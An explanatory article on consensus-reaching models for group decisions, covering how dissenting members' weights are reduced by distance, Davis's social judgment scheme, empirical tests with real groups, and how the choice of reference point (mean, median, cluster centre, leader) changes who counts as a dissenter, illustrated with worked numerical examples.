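# Reducing the weight of dissenting opinions by distance in consensus-reaching models

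## Group decisions, distance and agreement

When a committee has to settle on one number, such as an interest rate, a budget or a score for a grant application, its members rarely start from the same figure. Consensus-reaching models are mathematical procedures that combine the members' figures into one, measure how closely the members agree, and prescribe further rounds of discussion until agreement is high enough for a decision. Much of the work on these models comes from researchers in fuzzy logic and decision support. Many of their models give less weight to a member whose figure is far from the rest.

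The US central bank had such a member in September 2025. Its rate-setting committee voted eleven to one to cut interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, with Stephen Miran dissenting in favour of half a point (Federal Reserve, 2025). Policymakers' forecasts at the same meeting showed a wider gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Divided Fed Reaches Consensus on Risk Management Cut*, nine expected at most one further cut that year, nine expected two, and one expected more. That last forecast put the year-end rate at 2.875%. The forecasts are anonymous, but Kitco's *Miran's Fed dissent makes a splash, fails to sway the outcome* (2025) reported that analysts had no doubt this one was Miran's, and those at TD Securities linked it to President Trump's push for lower rates.

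A more extreme figure moves an average further, whereas a vote of eleven to one has the same result whether the dissenter wants half a point or two points. Averaging therefore raises the question of whether a member whose figure is far from everyone else's should count for less. That figure may be a mistake, an attempt to skew the result, or the only correct one, and its distance from the others is not enough to tell which.

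### Evaluations, distance and the collective opinion

Two invented groups rate a proposal on a scale from 0 to 1. Group A has five members, whose ratings are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, so the member at 1.0 is a lone outlier. Group B has ten members. Seven rate the proposal at 0.3, and the other three form a minority bloc that agrees on 0.8.

Each of these numbers is an *evaluation*, written x_i for member i. Where there are several options, a member's evaluation is a list of numbers. The *distance* between two evaluations measures how far apart they lie. Chiclana, Tapia García and colleagues, in *A Statistical Comparative Study of Different Similarity Measures of Consensus*, ask only three things of a distance: it is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it is zero from an evaluation to itself. Two formulas are especially common. For evaluations a and b with entries a_k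 and b_k,

absolute (or Manhattan) distance: d(a, b) = Σ |a_k − b_k|

Euclidean distance: d(a, b) = √ Σ (a_k − b_k)²

If one member rates two options at 0.2 and 0.9 and another rates them both at 0.5, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.4. The absolute distance is 0.7 and the Euclidean distance is 0.5. The two formulas give the same result when each evaluation is a single number, so distance in groups A and B is the gap between two numbers. It still depends on the *reference point*, the evaluation it is measured from. In group A, the member at 1.0 is 0.4 from the group's mean but 0.5 from its median.

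The *collective opinion*, c, is the single evaluation that results from combining all the others. Most models use a weighted average, in which w_i is the *weight* of member i:

c = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i

Palomares, Martínez and Herrera (2014), in *A Consensus Model to Detect and Manage Noncooperative Behaviors*, start every member at a weight of 1, which makes c the ordinary mean. A weight on its own says little, since doubling everybody's weight changes nothing. What counts is the *influence share*, a member's weight divided by the sum of all weights:

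s_i = w_i / Σ w_j

With equal weights, each member of group A has a share of 0.2, and the bloc of three in group B has a joint share of 0.3.

A short rearrangement shows why distance matters so much in an average. Let r be the average of everyone except member i. Then

c = r + s_i (x_i − r)

Dissenting members shift the collective opinion by their share of influence times their distance from the average of the others. In group A, the other four average 0.5, and the member at 1.0 moves the collective opinion by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.6. In group B, the three dissenters move it by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, from 0.3 to 0.45, an opinion nobody in the group holds. The shift is smaller if dissenters move closer to the others or have a smaller share of influence. A model that reduces weight with distance reduces the share.

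### Measuring agreement

Strictly, consensus means that everyone agrees about everything. Palomares and his co-authors consider this hard to achieve in practice, and add that groups have sometimes reached it through intimidation. The models therefore use a softer definition, attributed to Janusz Kacprzyk, in which a group has consensus if most of its members agree on the most important options. The *consensus degree* expresses the level of agreement as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all evaluations are identical.

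There are two usual ways to compute it, and García-Zamora, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *OWA Operators in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making*, set out both. One takes each member's distance from the collective opinion:

κ₁ = 1 − Σ s_i |x_i − c|

The other takes the distance between every pair of members, with n for the number of members and each pair counted once:

κ₂ = 1 − Σ [(s_i + s_j) / (n − 1)] |x_i − x_j|

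With equal weights, κ₁ is 1 minus the average distance to the mean, and κ₂ is 1 minus the average distance between two members. In group A, the five distances to the mean are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.4. They average 0.16, so κ₁ is 0.84. The ten pairs of members are 0.26 apart on average, so κ₂ is 0.74.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 | seven at 0.3, three at 0.8 |
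| Collective opinion (mean) | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| κ₁, from the collective opinion | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| κ₂, between pairs | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Group A agrees more closely by κ₁, but group B does by κ₂, because 24 of its 45 pairs agree perfectly, while the outlier in group A disagrees with everybody. Neither ranking is wrong, but saying that one group has "more consensus" than another means little without knowing the formula used.

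The *consensus threshold* is the consensus degree that a group must reach before it decides. No theory fixes its value. Chiclana and colleagues advise setting it very high when the consequences are serious, and lower when the group needs an answer urgently. Of groups A and B, only A could decide at once with a threshold of 0.8 and the first formula, and only B could with a threshold of 0.75 and the second formula.

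### Fuzzy preference relations

Many experiments in this field collect more than one number from each member. The usual format is the *fuzzy preference relation*, a table in which a member compares every option with every other. The entry p_lk, between 0 and 1, gives the strength of the member's preference for option l over option k. A value above 0.5 means the member prefers l, a value below 0.5 means the member prefers k, and 0.5 means indifference. Models usually require the two entries for a pair to add to 1, so a member who puts 0.89 for option 2 over option 1 must put 0.11 for option 1 over option 2. With four options, each member therefore makes six judgements.

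The earlier definitions apply entry by entry. Palomares and his co-authors compute the similarity of two members on one comparison as 1 − |difference| and average this over all pairs of members. They then average the results over the comparisons that involve each option, and finally over the options, to get one consensus degree for the whole group. The averages for single comparisons and single options show where members disagree.

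### One round of a consensus-reaching process

A *consensus-reaching process* is a repeated cycle of measuring agreement and advising members to revise. The moderator who runs it is traditionally a person, but in many newer models it is a program. Group A serves as the example here, with a threshold of 0.85. Palomares and his co-authors used that value to simulate a 50-member commission deciding whether to allow fossil fuel exploration in the Spanish province of Jaén.

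The members first give the moderator their evaluations. The moderator then computes the consensus degree, here κ₁ = 0.84, and compares it with the threshold of 0.85. If the degree had reached the threshold, the group would have gone on to its decision. Because it did not, the moderator works out which members should change their evaluations.

The same model uses a simple rule to choose which members to advise. The moderator computes each member's closeness to the collective opinion, 1 − |x_i − c|, and advises everyone whose closeness is below the group's average. In group A the closeness scores are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.6, with an average of 0.84. The moderator therefore advises the member whose opinion is 1.0 to lower it and the member whose opinion is 0.4 to raise it. Advising the latter is a little odd, since 0.4 is only 0.1 from the median. If the moderator measured closeness to the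 median instead, the rule would select only the member at 1.0.

If both comply, one moves from 1.0 to 0.8 and the other from 0.4 to 0.5. The collective opinion then drops slightly to 0.58, κ₁ rises to 0.90, and the process ends after one revision. If they refuse, the cycle starts again, up to a limit the group set beforehand (ten rounds in the Jaén case).

In group B the rule advises all three members at 0.8 to move and none of the seven at 0.3, even though every weight is still equal. This happens because the mean always lies nearer to the larger bloc, which leaves the minority further from it.

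*Managing experts behavior in large-scale consensus reaching processes with uninorm aggregation operators* (Quesada, Palomares and Martínez, 2015) refers to a "collaboration contract", under which members accept in advance that they will bring their opinions closer together. This agreement entitles the moderator to expect movement, so refusing the moderator's advice or moving away from the group counts as *non-cooperative behaviour*. The models assume the contract, however, and a member who never agreed to it, or who agreed to discuss but not to yield, does not breach it by keeping the same opinion. If the rounds run out without consensus, Quesada and colleagues list several ways to finish: hand the decision to a subgroup, hold a community-building session, take a simple majority vote, or exclude the members who do not contribute to consensus.

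Chiclana and colleagues worked through a longer case, with four members, four options and a threshold of 0.9. They measured similarity with the Jaccard formula, which compares two lists of numbers through their products and is comparatively strict. The consensus degree rose over the first five rounds from 0.43 to 0.53, 0.60, 0.69 and 0.78. The cosine formula, which is more lenient, gave 0.876 for the same fifth-round evaluations. They switched to the cosine for the sixth round, obtained 0.917 and stopped.

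So part of the final rise came from the change of formula, not from any member changing their preferences. In the sixth-round tables, one member still preferred option 4 to option 2 at a strength of 0.88, the same as in the first round, while the other three preferred option 2. A group can pass a high threshold despite sharp dissent because the consensus degree is an average over many comparisons.

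The choice of formula matters beyond this one case. The same study generated random preference tables for groups of 4 to 12 members and compared five distance and similarity formulas, two at a time. On single comparisons between options, at least seven of the ten pairings gave significantly different consensus degrees at every combination of group size and number of options. The absolute and Euclidean distances agreed most often.

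### Changing minds and changing weights

In the walk through group A, agreement rose because two members revised their evaluations, ideally because the discussion had persuaded them. The formulas would give the same result if the members had given in from fatigue, but either way the members chose the new figures themselves. García-Zamora and colleagues also describe automatic processes, in which an algorithm changes the evaluations without asking for approval, even though the members may not have changed their minds. One family of these, minimum cost consensus, finds the changes with the lowest total cost that bring everyone within a fixed distance of the collective opinion. Some versions also require the consensus degree to reach the threshold.

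A model can also raise measured agreement by changing the weights while every evaluation stays the same, because weights appear in the formula for the collective opinion and, in most models, in the consensus degree as well. If three members with equal weights give evaluations of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the collective opinion is 0.4 and κ₁ is 0.73. Setting the third member's weight to zero lowers the collective opinion to 0.2 and raises κ₁ to 1, which means full consensus, even though the third member is as opposed as before. Few models go this far in one step, but any reduction of a distant member's weight pushes the result in the same direction.

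The effect of reducing a dissenter's weight depends on where the reduced weight is applied. Palomares and his co-authors distinguish partial penalising, where it affects only the collective opinion, from full penalising, where it also affects the consensus degree. With partial penalising, the dissenter loses influence over the result, but the disagreement still counts in full when the moderator checks the consensus degree against the threshold. With full penalising, the disagreement counts for less in that check too.

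The pairwise measure also requires choosing how much a pair counts when one of its members has lost weight. Palomares and his co-authors give the pair the smaller of the two weights. In the example with three members, both pairs that include the dissenter then drop out, and the consensus degree is again 1. The formula for κ₂ given earlier instead adds the two members' influence shares, so the dissenter's disagreement with the other two still counts, and κ₂ rises only from 0.6 to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.85, this group would decide at once under the first rule but need another round under the second.

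## Davis's model of how groups weight distant members

In 1996 James Davis, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed that a member's influence on a group's numerical decision falls exponentially with the distance between that member's opinion and those of the other members. He wanted to predict what juries and committees decide. The proposal extended a theory he had published in 1973 for groups that choose among a few fixed options.

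### Social decision schemes

Davis's 1973 theory relates what members favour before a discussion to what the group decides after it. It does this through a *social decision scheme*, a rule that gives the probability of each decision for every possible split of opinion. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, illustrate several such schemes with groups of eleven choosing between "guilty" and "not guilty". Under a simple majority scheme, a group that starts with six members for guilty and five against always decides on guilty. Under a proportionality scheme, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the members, so the same group has a 55% chance of convicting, and a lone dissenter wins 9% of the time. Under "truth wins", the group chooses the correct answer if even one member holds it at the start.

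In mathematical form, a scheme is a table D with a row for every possible split and a column for every option. The entry d_ij is the probability that a group starting from split i chooses option j. If π lists the probabilities of the splits and P lists those of the decisions, then

P = πD

Suppose that 60% of people would convict after hearing a case, and that groups of eleven form at random. The binomial probability that at least six members of a group favor conviction is 0.75, so 75% of groups would convict under a simple majority scheme, compared with 60% under proportionality.

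Psychologists test a scheme by comparing its predictions with real groups' decisions. Kerr and his co-authors knew of no study in which proportionality, the counterpart of giving every member equal weight, had described real groups accurately.

A scheme can differ from the group's official voting rule. As Kerr and colleagues stress, D sums up everything that happens between the first opinions and the decision, including persuasion, conformity and the correction of errors. A jury that must be unanimous can still follow a majority scheme if the smaller side usually gives in.

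The theory is poorly suited to numerical judgments. With n options and r members, D has (n + r − 1)! / (r! (n − 1)!) rows. That is 13 rows for a jury of twelve with two verdicts, but almost 97 million for five members who can each give any whole number from 0 to 100. D would also treat the options as unrelated labels, so 0.6 would be as different from 0.5 as 1.0 is. Majorities are also rare when members can pick any number. In group A, with its ratings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, only two of the five members agree exactly, and the group may well settle on a figure that none of them proposed.

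### The social judgment scheme

Davis's solution was the *social judgment scheme*. It predicts the group's decision, G, as a weighted average of the evaluations that members hold before the discussion:

G = Σ s_j x_j

Here s_j is member j's influence share, and the weight behind it is

w_j = Σ exp(−θ |x_j − x_k|), summed over all other members k

where θ, the *decay rate*, is a positive constant. Each of the other members adds a number between 0 and 1 to w_j. The number is 1 if the two evaluations are identical and shrinks towards 0 as the gap between them grows, so members with many close neighbours have large weights.

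Each term can be read as a measure of how seriously member k takes member j. There is some evidence that individuals discount distant views in this way. In *The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change*, Luling Huang (2020) gave 448 people a message advocating a sentence of a certain number of years and compared four mathematical models of their responses. In the best-fitting model, distance from a reader's own belief lowered the weight of the message without changing where the reader thought the message stood. However, these were individuals reading a text, and a group's decision also depends on who speaks, who yields and who is in charge.

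In group A, the member at 1.0 is 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 away from the others. With θ = 1, the four terms are 0.55, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.67, which add up to a weight of 2.43. The five members' weights total 15.74, so this member has about 15% of the influence instead of the 20% that equal weights would give. The predicted decision is 0.578, slightly below the mean of 0.6.

If the members had rated the proposal from 0 to 10, their evaluations would have been 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10. With θ still at 1, the dissenter's share would have dropped to about 0.6%.

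| Evaluation on the 0–1 scale | Share, 0–1 scale | Share, 0–10 scale | Share, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20.2% | 16.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 (each of two members) | 21.7% | 33.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 21.0% | 16.8% | under 0.01% |
| 1.0 | 15.5% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| Predicted decision, converted to 0–1 | 0.578 | 0.504 | 0.500 |

A bloc of dissenters fares better than a lone dissenter. In group B, seven members are at 0.3 and three are at 0.8, so each of the three has two allies at a distance of zero. With θ = 1, their joint share falls from 30% to 25.5% on the 0–1 scale and to 12.7% on the 0–10 scale. As θ grows, their share approaches 12.5% but never falls below it. In that limit, only identical evaluations support each other, so each of the three has a weight of 2 and each of the seven has a weight of 6, which gives the three a joint weight of 6 out of 48. The lone member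 of group A has no ally, so that member's share approaches zero.

### The decay rate depends on the unit

Group A's opinions are the same in each column of the table. Writing 0.4 as 4 multiplies every distance by ten, which has the same effect on the exponential as raising θ from 1 to 10. Because θ is a decay rate per scale point, its value has no meaning without the scale. Multiplying the distances by ten requires dividing θ by ten to keep the prediction unchanged. A θ of 1 on a 0–1 scale corresponds to 0.1 on a 0–10 scale and 0.01 on a 0–100 scale.

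A term falls to one half at a distance of ln 2 / θ, which is 0.69 points when θ = 1. On a 0–1 scale, that is more than two thirds of the range, so even strong disagreement reduces the term only mildly. On a 0–100 scale, it is less than 1% of the range, so two members who differ by ten points hardly support each other.

Even so, practical applications of the model have customarily set θ to 1, as Yundong Huang notes in *Dynamic Social Judgment Scheme (DSJS) with Information Lag*. Huang's simulation follows three doughnut sellers whose information about customers' tastes changes every minute. By the 200th minute, their figures are more than a hundred units apart, and with θ = 1 the seller furthest from the other two would have practically no influence.

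In *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, Pape (2020) applies θ = 1 to scores from 0 to 100. If three assessors score a candidate at 40, 50 and 70, the one at 70 has about 0.002% of the influence, and the prediction is 45, the average of 40 and 50. With a panel of three and scores at least several points apart, the formula therefore comes close to averaging the two closest scores and ignoring the third.

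The choice of units causes the most trouble when the judgments are amounts of money. Suppose three jurors propose damages of $50,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and an analyst enters the figures in dollars. The largest term is exp(−10,000), which an ordinary computer program rounds to zero, so each juror's share of the weight becomes zero divided by zero. If the analyst enters the awards in units of $100,000 instead, the shares are all between 31% and 35%.

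Dividing every distance by the length of the scale removes the unit, so values of θ from different studies can be compared. This works for ratings but not for damages, which have no natural upper limit. People may also judge a gap relative to the range they have in mind, so that ten years seems a bigger difference when the longest prison sentence they can imagine is 20 years than when it is 50. Luling Huang's experiment therefore varied both the upper bound and the sentence that the message advocated.

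### Tests with real groups

*The Committee Charge, Framing Interpersonal Agreement, and Consensus Models* (Davis, Zarnoth and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment in which groups decided how much money to allocate to an AIDS awareness programme. The researchers told some groups to concentrate on the task, told others to concentrate on relations between members, and gave the rest no such instruction. Groups with either instruction allocated less on average than those with none, and groups generally allocated less than people who worked alone. The social judgment scheme predicted the groups' figures accurately in all three conditions, while the rival models did not. Because the instructions changed how much the groups allocated, the scheme's accuracy in each condition is better evidence for it than a good fit to the pooled results would be.

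Weighting by distance produces a lower figure from groups than from individuals if a few members start far above the rest, as in group A. But a lower figure is not by itself evidence for the model. Davis and colleagues instead attributed the drop to discussion, which strengthened the members' sense of a norm, and to the instructions, which strengthened it further.

Hulbert, Parks and colleagues (1999), in *The Plaintiff Bias in Mock Civil Jury Decision Making*, studied a norm of this kind, a tendency to favour an individual who sues a corporation. Some of their six-person mock juries had to agree on an award, others only discussed the case, and some jurors worked alone. Juries awarded more than individuals did. The bias affected members' opinions in the groups that only discussed the case, but not in those that had to decide. Later papers often cite this experiment in support of the social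 judgment scheme, but it also draws attention to a limitation of the formula, which includes only the evaluations members held before discussion. If discussion changes those evaluations, the prediction can be right only if the change happens to resemble a loss of weight for outlying members.

Yohsuke Ohtsubo, Ayumi Masuchi and Daisuke Nakanishi tested the model in 2002 on *group polarisation*, the tendency of groups to end up closer to an extreme than their members' initial average. Distance weighting can produce this without any member becoming more extreme. If five members start at 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 on a 0–1 scale, their mean is 0.7, but the model gives less weight to the member at 0.3 and predicts a decision of 0.72 with θ = 1, or 0.80 with θ = 10. Pape counts the 2002 experiment, the AIDS allocation study and two others as good evidence for the model.

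The evidence applies only to some kinds of task. Pape considers the model the wrong choice if members with extreme opinions can demonstrate that they are right, hold power over the others, or are known as the group's experts. In *Collective Estimation*, Bonner, Sillito and Baumann (2007) asked groups to estimate quantities with or without a frame of reference for comparison. With one, the best-fitting models gave influence to accurate or expert members. Without one, Bonner and his co-authors had expected extroversion or closeness to the other members to explain the results, and extroversion fitted best. Closeness did not fit best in either condition.

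These results make sense under the 1973 theory. Its "truth wins" scheme covers a lone member who can prove they are right. The social judgment scheme has no equivalent because its only input is the members' numbers, so it gives the same weight to a proven answer and a wild guess if they are equally far from everyone else's.

### Rival descriptions

Verlin Hinsz's *Group Decision Making with Responses of a Quantitative Nature* (1999) extends the theory of social decision schemes to quantities. In that framework, researchers can compare the social judgment scheme with other candidate rules, including simpler ones such as taking the mean or the median.

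The median is a serious alternative to Davis's model. *How Individual Preferences Get Aggregated in Groups* (Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, 2013) found that the median member had a significant impact on the decision when groups deliberated freely about how to return gifts and which lotteries to choose. Groups like A hardly distinguish the two accounts, since the median is 0.5 and the social judgment scheme with a high decay rate predicts 0.504. Groups with a sizeable minority that agrees among itself, such as B, are a better test. For B, the median is 0.3, the mean is 0.45, and the social judgment scheme predicts 0.43 with θ = 1 and 0.36 with θ = 10.

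Paul Zarnoth, a co-author of the AIDS allocation study, developed another rival model in a dissertation that Davis supervised, *The Distance-Exclusion Model of Quantitative Decisions Made by Groups* (1998). It also covers small groups whose members have roughly equal status, such as managers setting a deadline or jurors awarding damages. Judging by its name, the model excludes distant members, whereas Davis's formula reduces their influence gradually. Zarnoth estimated the model's parameters and then tested a more specific version on two further sets of data. It predicted best when the decision was important and had no demonstrably correct answer, a restriction similar to the one Pape places on the social judgment scheme.

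Showing members an average during an experiment can also spoil the comparison. Pape observed that participants in a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office, who saw the median of their scores before discussing them, adopted it for 31 of 35 options. Pape attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. Displaying the collective opinion in each round of a consensus-reaching process may have a similar effect. If so, the agreement that follows would be poor evidence that the displayed figure was a good one.

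### From a prediction to a rule

Even if the social judgment scheme predicted every group's decision exactly, that would not show that groups are right to discount distant members, because an accurate model of a group includes the group's mistakes. Kerr and his co-authors used the older theory to show how large those mistakes can become. Suppose 50% of jurors would convict on the evidence alone, but 60% would convict if they also learned something irrelevant, such as what the defendant looks like. The irrelevant fact raises the conviction rate by 10 percentage points among individuals, but by 25 points, from 50% to 75%, in groups of eleven that follow a simple majority scheme. Across studies of 15 biases, they found that group discussion sometimes reduced the bias, sometimes left it unchanged and most often amplified it, though no pattern clearly dominated.

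Pape used the social judgment scheme only as a forecast. Three employees of a London e-commerce company scored 40 applicants for a pricing analyst job, and a program used the predicted scores to suggest which applicant they should discuss next. It hid the predictions from the panel to avoid biasing it. Several times, a panellist gave an extreme score after noticing something the others had missed, such as a detail buried in a CV, and the panel's agreed score was close to the extreme one and far from the prediction. The panellists concluded that automatic averaging would have been inappropriate for their task. A wrong prediction only affected the order of discussion, but using it as the final score could have denied a good candidate an interview.

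Tundjungsari, Istiyanto and colleagues (2012), in *Achieving Consensus with Individual Centrality Approach*, turned the scheme into a decision rule for citizens' groups. Their model measures distance from a leader, whom the group chooses by reputation. The leader always has a weight of 1 and cannot revise her evaluations. Other members also have a weight of 1 on any option for which their distance d from her is within a tolerance. Outside the tolerance, the weight is

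w = exp(−θ × (d − tolerance))

The experiments with Davis's model offer little support for this version because they concern distance from the other members. Pape also considers the original model unsuitable for some cases, including when a leader has unusual views.

In the worked example, two members and a leader evaluate five community projects. The group wants a consensus level of 0.9, which sets the tolerance at 0.1. These are the initial evaluations for two of the projects, with the weights in brackets:

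| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project a1 | 0.90 (0.951) | 0.51 (0.869) | 0.75 (1) |
| Project a2 | 0.90 (1) | 0.31 (0.613) | 0.90 (1) |

On a2, member 2 is 0.59 from the leader, which is 0.49 beyond the tolerance. The paper uses θ for both the consensus level and the decay rate, so θ should be 0.9 here and the weight should be exp(−0.9 × 0.49) = 0.643. The printed 0.613 is exp(−0.49), and every other printed weight below 1 also matches θ = 1. Correcting the weights does not change the order of a1 and a2. The double use of θ is a bigger concern, because a group cannot raise the consensus level without also making the penalty steeper.

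The model then multiplies each evaluation by its weight and adds up the results for each project. It does not divide by the total weight, as a weighted average would. On the initial evaluations, this decides which project comes first:

| Method | a1 | a2 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.720 | 0.703 | a1 |
| Weighted sum, as in the model | 2.049 | 1.990 | a1 |
| Weighted sum divided by total weight | 0.727 | 0.762 | a2 |
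| Davis's formula with θ = 1 | 0.724 | 0.745 | a2 |

If the weighted ratings are not divided by the total weight, lowering a member's weight always lowers a project's total, even when that member opposes the project. Member 2 rates a2 at only 0.31, and the penalty shrinks that contribution to 0.19. A rule meant to reduce the influence of a member who disagrees with the leader therefore lowers the total of the leader's favourite project. Dividing by the total weight corrects this, so member 2's low rating pulls a2 down less than it does in the plain mean.

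Tundjungsari and colleagues do not rank the projects at this stage. Their rule lets a member keep their evaluations if these are within the tolerance on at least half of the projects. Member 1 is within it on three of the five projects, but member 2 is within it on only one and has to revise. Member 2 then raises the rating of a2 from 0.31 to 0.90, the same as the leader's. Project a2 now wins by 2.70 to 2.27 in the published ranking, and it would also win by 0.90 to 0.77 if the scores were divided by the total weight. The revision hides the flaw in the sum, which would have affected the result if member 2 had refused to revise.

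Part of member 2's initial distance came from the scale of their criterion weights rather than their view of the projects. Members rate each project on urgency, community impact and the quality of its plan, and choose how much each criterion counts. The leader's three criterion weights add up to 1, but member 2's add up to 0.7, so member 2's overall evaluation of a project could not exceed 0.7. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would raise member 2's evaluation of a1 from 0.51 to 0.73, against the leader's 0.75. The model therefore gave member 2 less weight on a1 even though, after rescaling, the two almost exactly agree.

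## What distance is measured from

Who counts as a dissenter depends on the point from which distance is measured. In the model of Tundjungsari and colleagues, a member's weight depends on their distance from the leader. If the leader of group A were the member who gave a rating of 1.0, the other four would all be dissenters, even though their ratings lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

The most familiar reference point is the group's average. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) describes opinions far from this average as "fringe opinions", which may receive little weight because nobody else takes them seriously. But a fringe opinion also shifts the average it is compared with.

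### Mean, median and the other members

With equal weights, one of five members can move the mean by at most a fifth of the scale. On a scale with no upper limit, such as damages, one member can move the mean without limit. An extreme member pulls the mean toward their own opinion and away from members on the other side. Group A's mean is 0.6, so the member at 0.6 is at a distance of 0 and the member at 0.4 is at a distance of 0.2. Without the member at 1.0, the mean would be 0.5, and the members at 0.4 and 0.6 would each be 0.1 from it.

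The member at 1.0 cannot move group A's median. The other four ratings are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the median is 0.5 whatever the fifth member chooses. Mazurek (2015), in *On a Preference Analysis in a Group Decision Making*, gives a similar example in which five directors propose investing 190, 200, 230, 250 and 310 thousand dollars. The mean is 236 and the median 230. If the highest proposal were 1,000 instead of 310, the mean would rise to 374 and the median would stay at 230.

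The median is much less stable in a group that splits into two blocs of similar size. If five members are at 0.3 and five at 0.8, every value from 0.3 to 0.8 is a median, and an eleventh member can place it anywhere in that range. In group B, the median is the majority's rating, so the majority is at a distance of zero from it and the minority at 0.5. Their distances from the mean are 0.15 and 0.35.

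A model can also compare members with each other instead of with a central point. Most procedures for advising members use the collective opinion, as Dong and Zhou (2017) point out in *A Continuous Opinion Dynamic Model in Co-evolving Networks*, but "peer to peer" models use the distances between members, which can save computation. Davis's social judgment scheme also uses these distances. In group A, the member at 1.0 is on average 0.5 from the others, and the member at 0.4 is on average 0.25 from the others. In a group of five, one extreme member can add at most a quarter of the scale to anyone else's average distance.

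The choice of reference point matters most for someone who stands between two camps. Suppose five members are at 0.2, five at 0.8 and one at 0.5. The mean and the median are both 0.5, so the middle member is the least dissenting by either standard. Davis's formula with θ = 10 gives that member only 1.2% of the influence, well below an equal share of 9.1%. A member's weight in that formula comes almost entirely from close neighbours, and someone who proposes a compromise before anyone else has moved has none.

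### Cluster centres

Another approach is to first sort the members into clusters of similar opinion. Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty*, propose this for problems such as climate negotiations, where nobody can force the parties to comply. Their procedure finds a centre for each cluster and then a centre of those centres, which a mediator can put forward as a proposal. Each centre is a Fréchet barycentre, the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances. For numbers this is the weighted mean, but the definition also covers opinions expressed as curves or probability distributions.

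Koundouri and colleagues want a proposal that all clusters will accept, and do not use it to penalise distant members. Measuring distance from that proposal instead of the mean would change the treatment of minorities considerably. If both clusters in group B count equally, the centre of centres is 0.55, and all ten members are 0.25 away from it. Weighting the clusters by size gives the ordinary mean of 0.45. The procedure does not fix the weights, which can also reflect a cluster's power or its readiness to move.

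Weighting clusters equally can give one person a great deal of power. If the member at 1.0 in group A forms a cluster alone, the centre of centres is 0.75. The member at 0.4 is then the largest dissenter, 0.35 from that centre, while the member at 1.0 is only 0.25 from it.

| Reference | Position in A | Distance of the member at 1.0 | Position in B | Distance of the seven | Distance of the three |
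|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Other members (average distance) | none | 0.5 | none | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Centre of two equal clusters | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leader at 1.0 in A, 0.8 in B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

### The ranking with the smallest total distance

When members rank options instead of scoring them, there may be no obvious middle. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from the members' rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options they put in opposite order. *A new consensus ranking approach for correlated ordinal information* (González-Arteaga, Alcantud and de Andrés Calle, 2016) describes the rule as a landmark among distance-based methods. The rule extends the idea of the median, since for single numbers the value with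 the smallest total distance is always a median. If more than half of the members submit the same ranking, the rule chooses it whatever the others submit.

In an example from Mazurek, six people rank seven candidates, a to g, for a managerial post. Mazurek reports a unique consensus ranking, c a d f b g e, with a total distance of 15, and identifies members 4 and 5 as outliers because their distances are above the average. But the sixth member's ranking, c d a f g e b, differs from the consensus on three pairs and not two, so the total is 16. Two other rankings have the same total, and they happen to be those of members 1 and 3. The choice among the three changes who is an outlier:

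| Reference ranking | Distances of members 1 to 6 | Members above the average of 2.67 |
|---|---|---|
| a c d f b g e (member 1) | 0, 3, 2, 4, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| c a d f b g e | 1, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| c d a f b g e (member 3) | 2, 3, 0, 4, 5, 2 | 2, 4, 5 |

Members 2 and 6 are outliers under some of these rankings but not others, although all three rankings fit the group equally well. Mazurek suggests asking outliers to revise their rankings or excluding them from the decision, so the choice of ranking can affect how these two members are treated. A group that splits evenly into two opposed blocs has the same problem on a larger scale, because every member has the same total distance from the others and Mazurek's procedure of removing the most distant members would remove everybody.

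A rule that minimises total distance can also be more sensitive to extreme opinions than the median is. González-Arteaga and her co-authors use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the options. They prove that their consensus ranking is the one closest to the average of the members' scores, and an extreme ranking shifts that average.

### Leaving a member out of their own reference

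A mean that includes the member under judgment makes that member look closer to the group than they are. If r_i is the average of everyone except member i, the earlier formula c = r_i + s_i (x_i − r_i) gives

x_i − c = (1 − s_i)(x_i − r_i)

The member at 1.0 in group A has a 0.2 share in the collective opinion, so their distance from it, 0.4, is only 80% of their distance from the others' average, 0.5. This hardly matters when the weights are equal, because measuring each member's distance from the others' average instead would make every distance in group A 1.25 times as long. For an exponential weight, that has the same effect as raising the decay rate by a quarter.

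Including a member's own opinion in the reference matters much more when weights are unequal. Suppose the member at 1.0 is a chair with a weight of 4, and the others each have a weight of 1. The collective opinion is then 0.75. The chair is 0.25 from it and the member at 0.4 is 0.35 from it, so a moderator would regard the member at 0.4 as the main dissenter. If the moderator instead measures each member's distance from the collective opinion of the others, the chair's distance is 0.5 and the distance of the member at 0.4 is 0.4, so the chair becomes the main dissenter.

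When a model measures every member's distance from the same weighted group opinion, members with more weight pull that opinion closer to their own evaluations. This shortens their distance, which lets them keep their weight. A member's own evaluation is not evidence that others agree with it, so the reference used to judge that member should leave it out.

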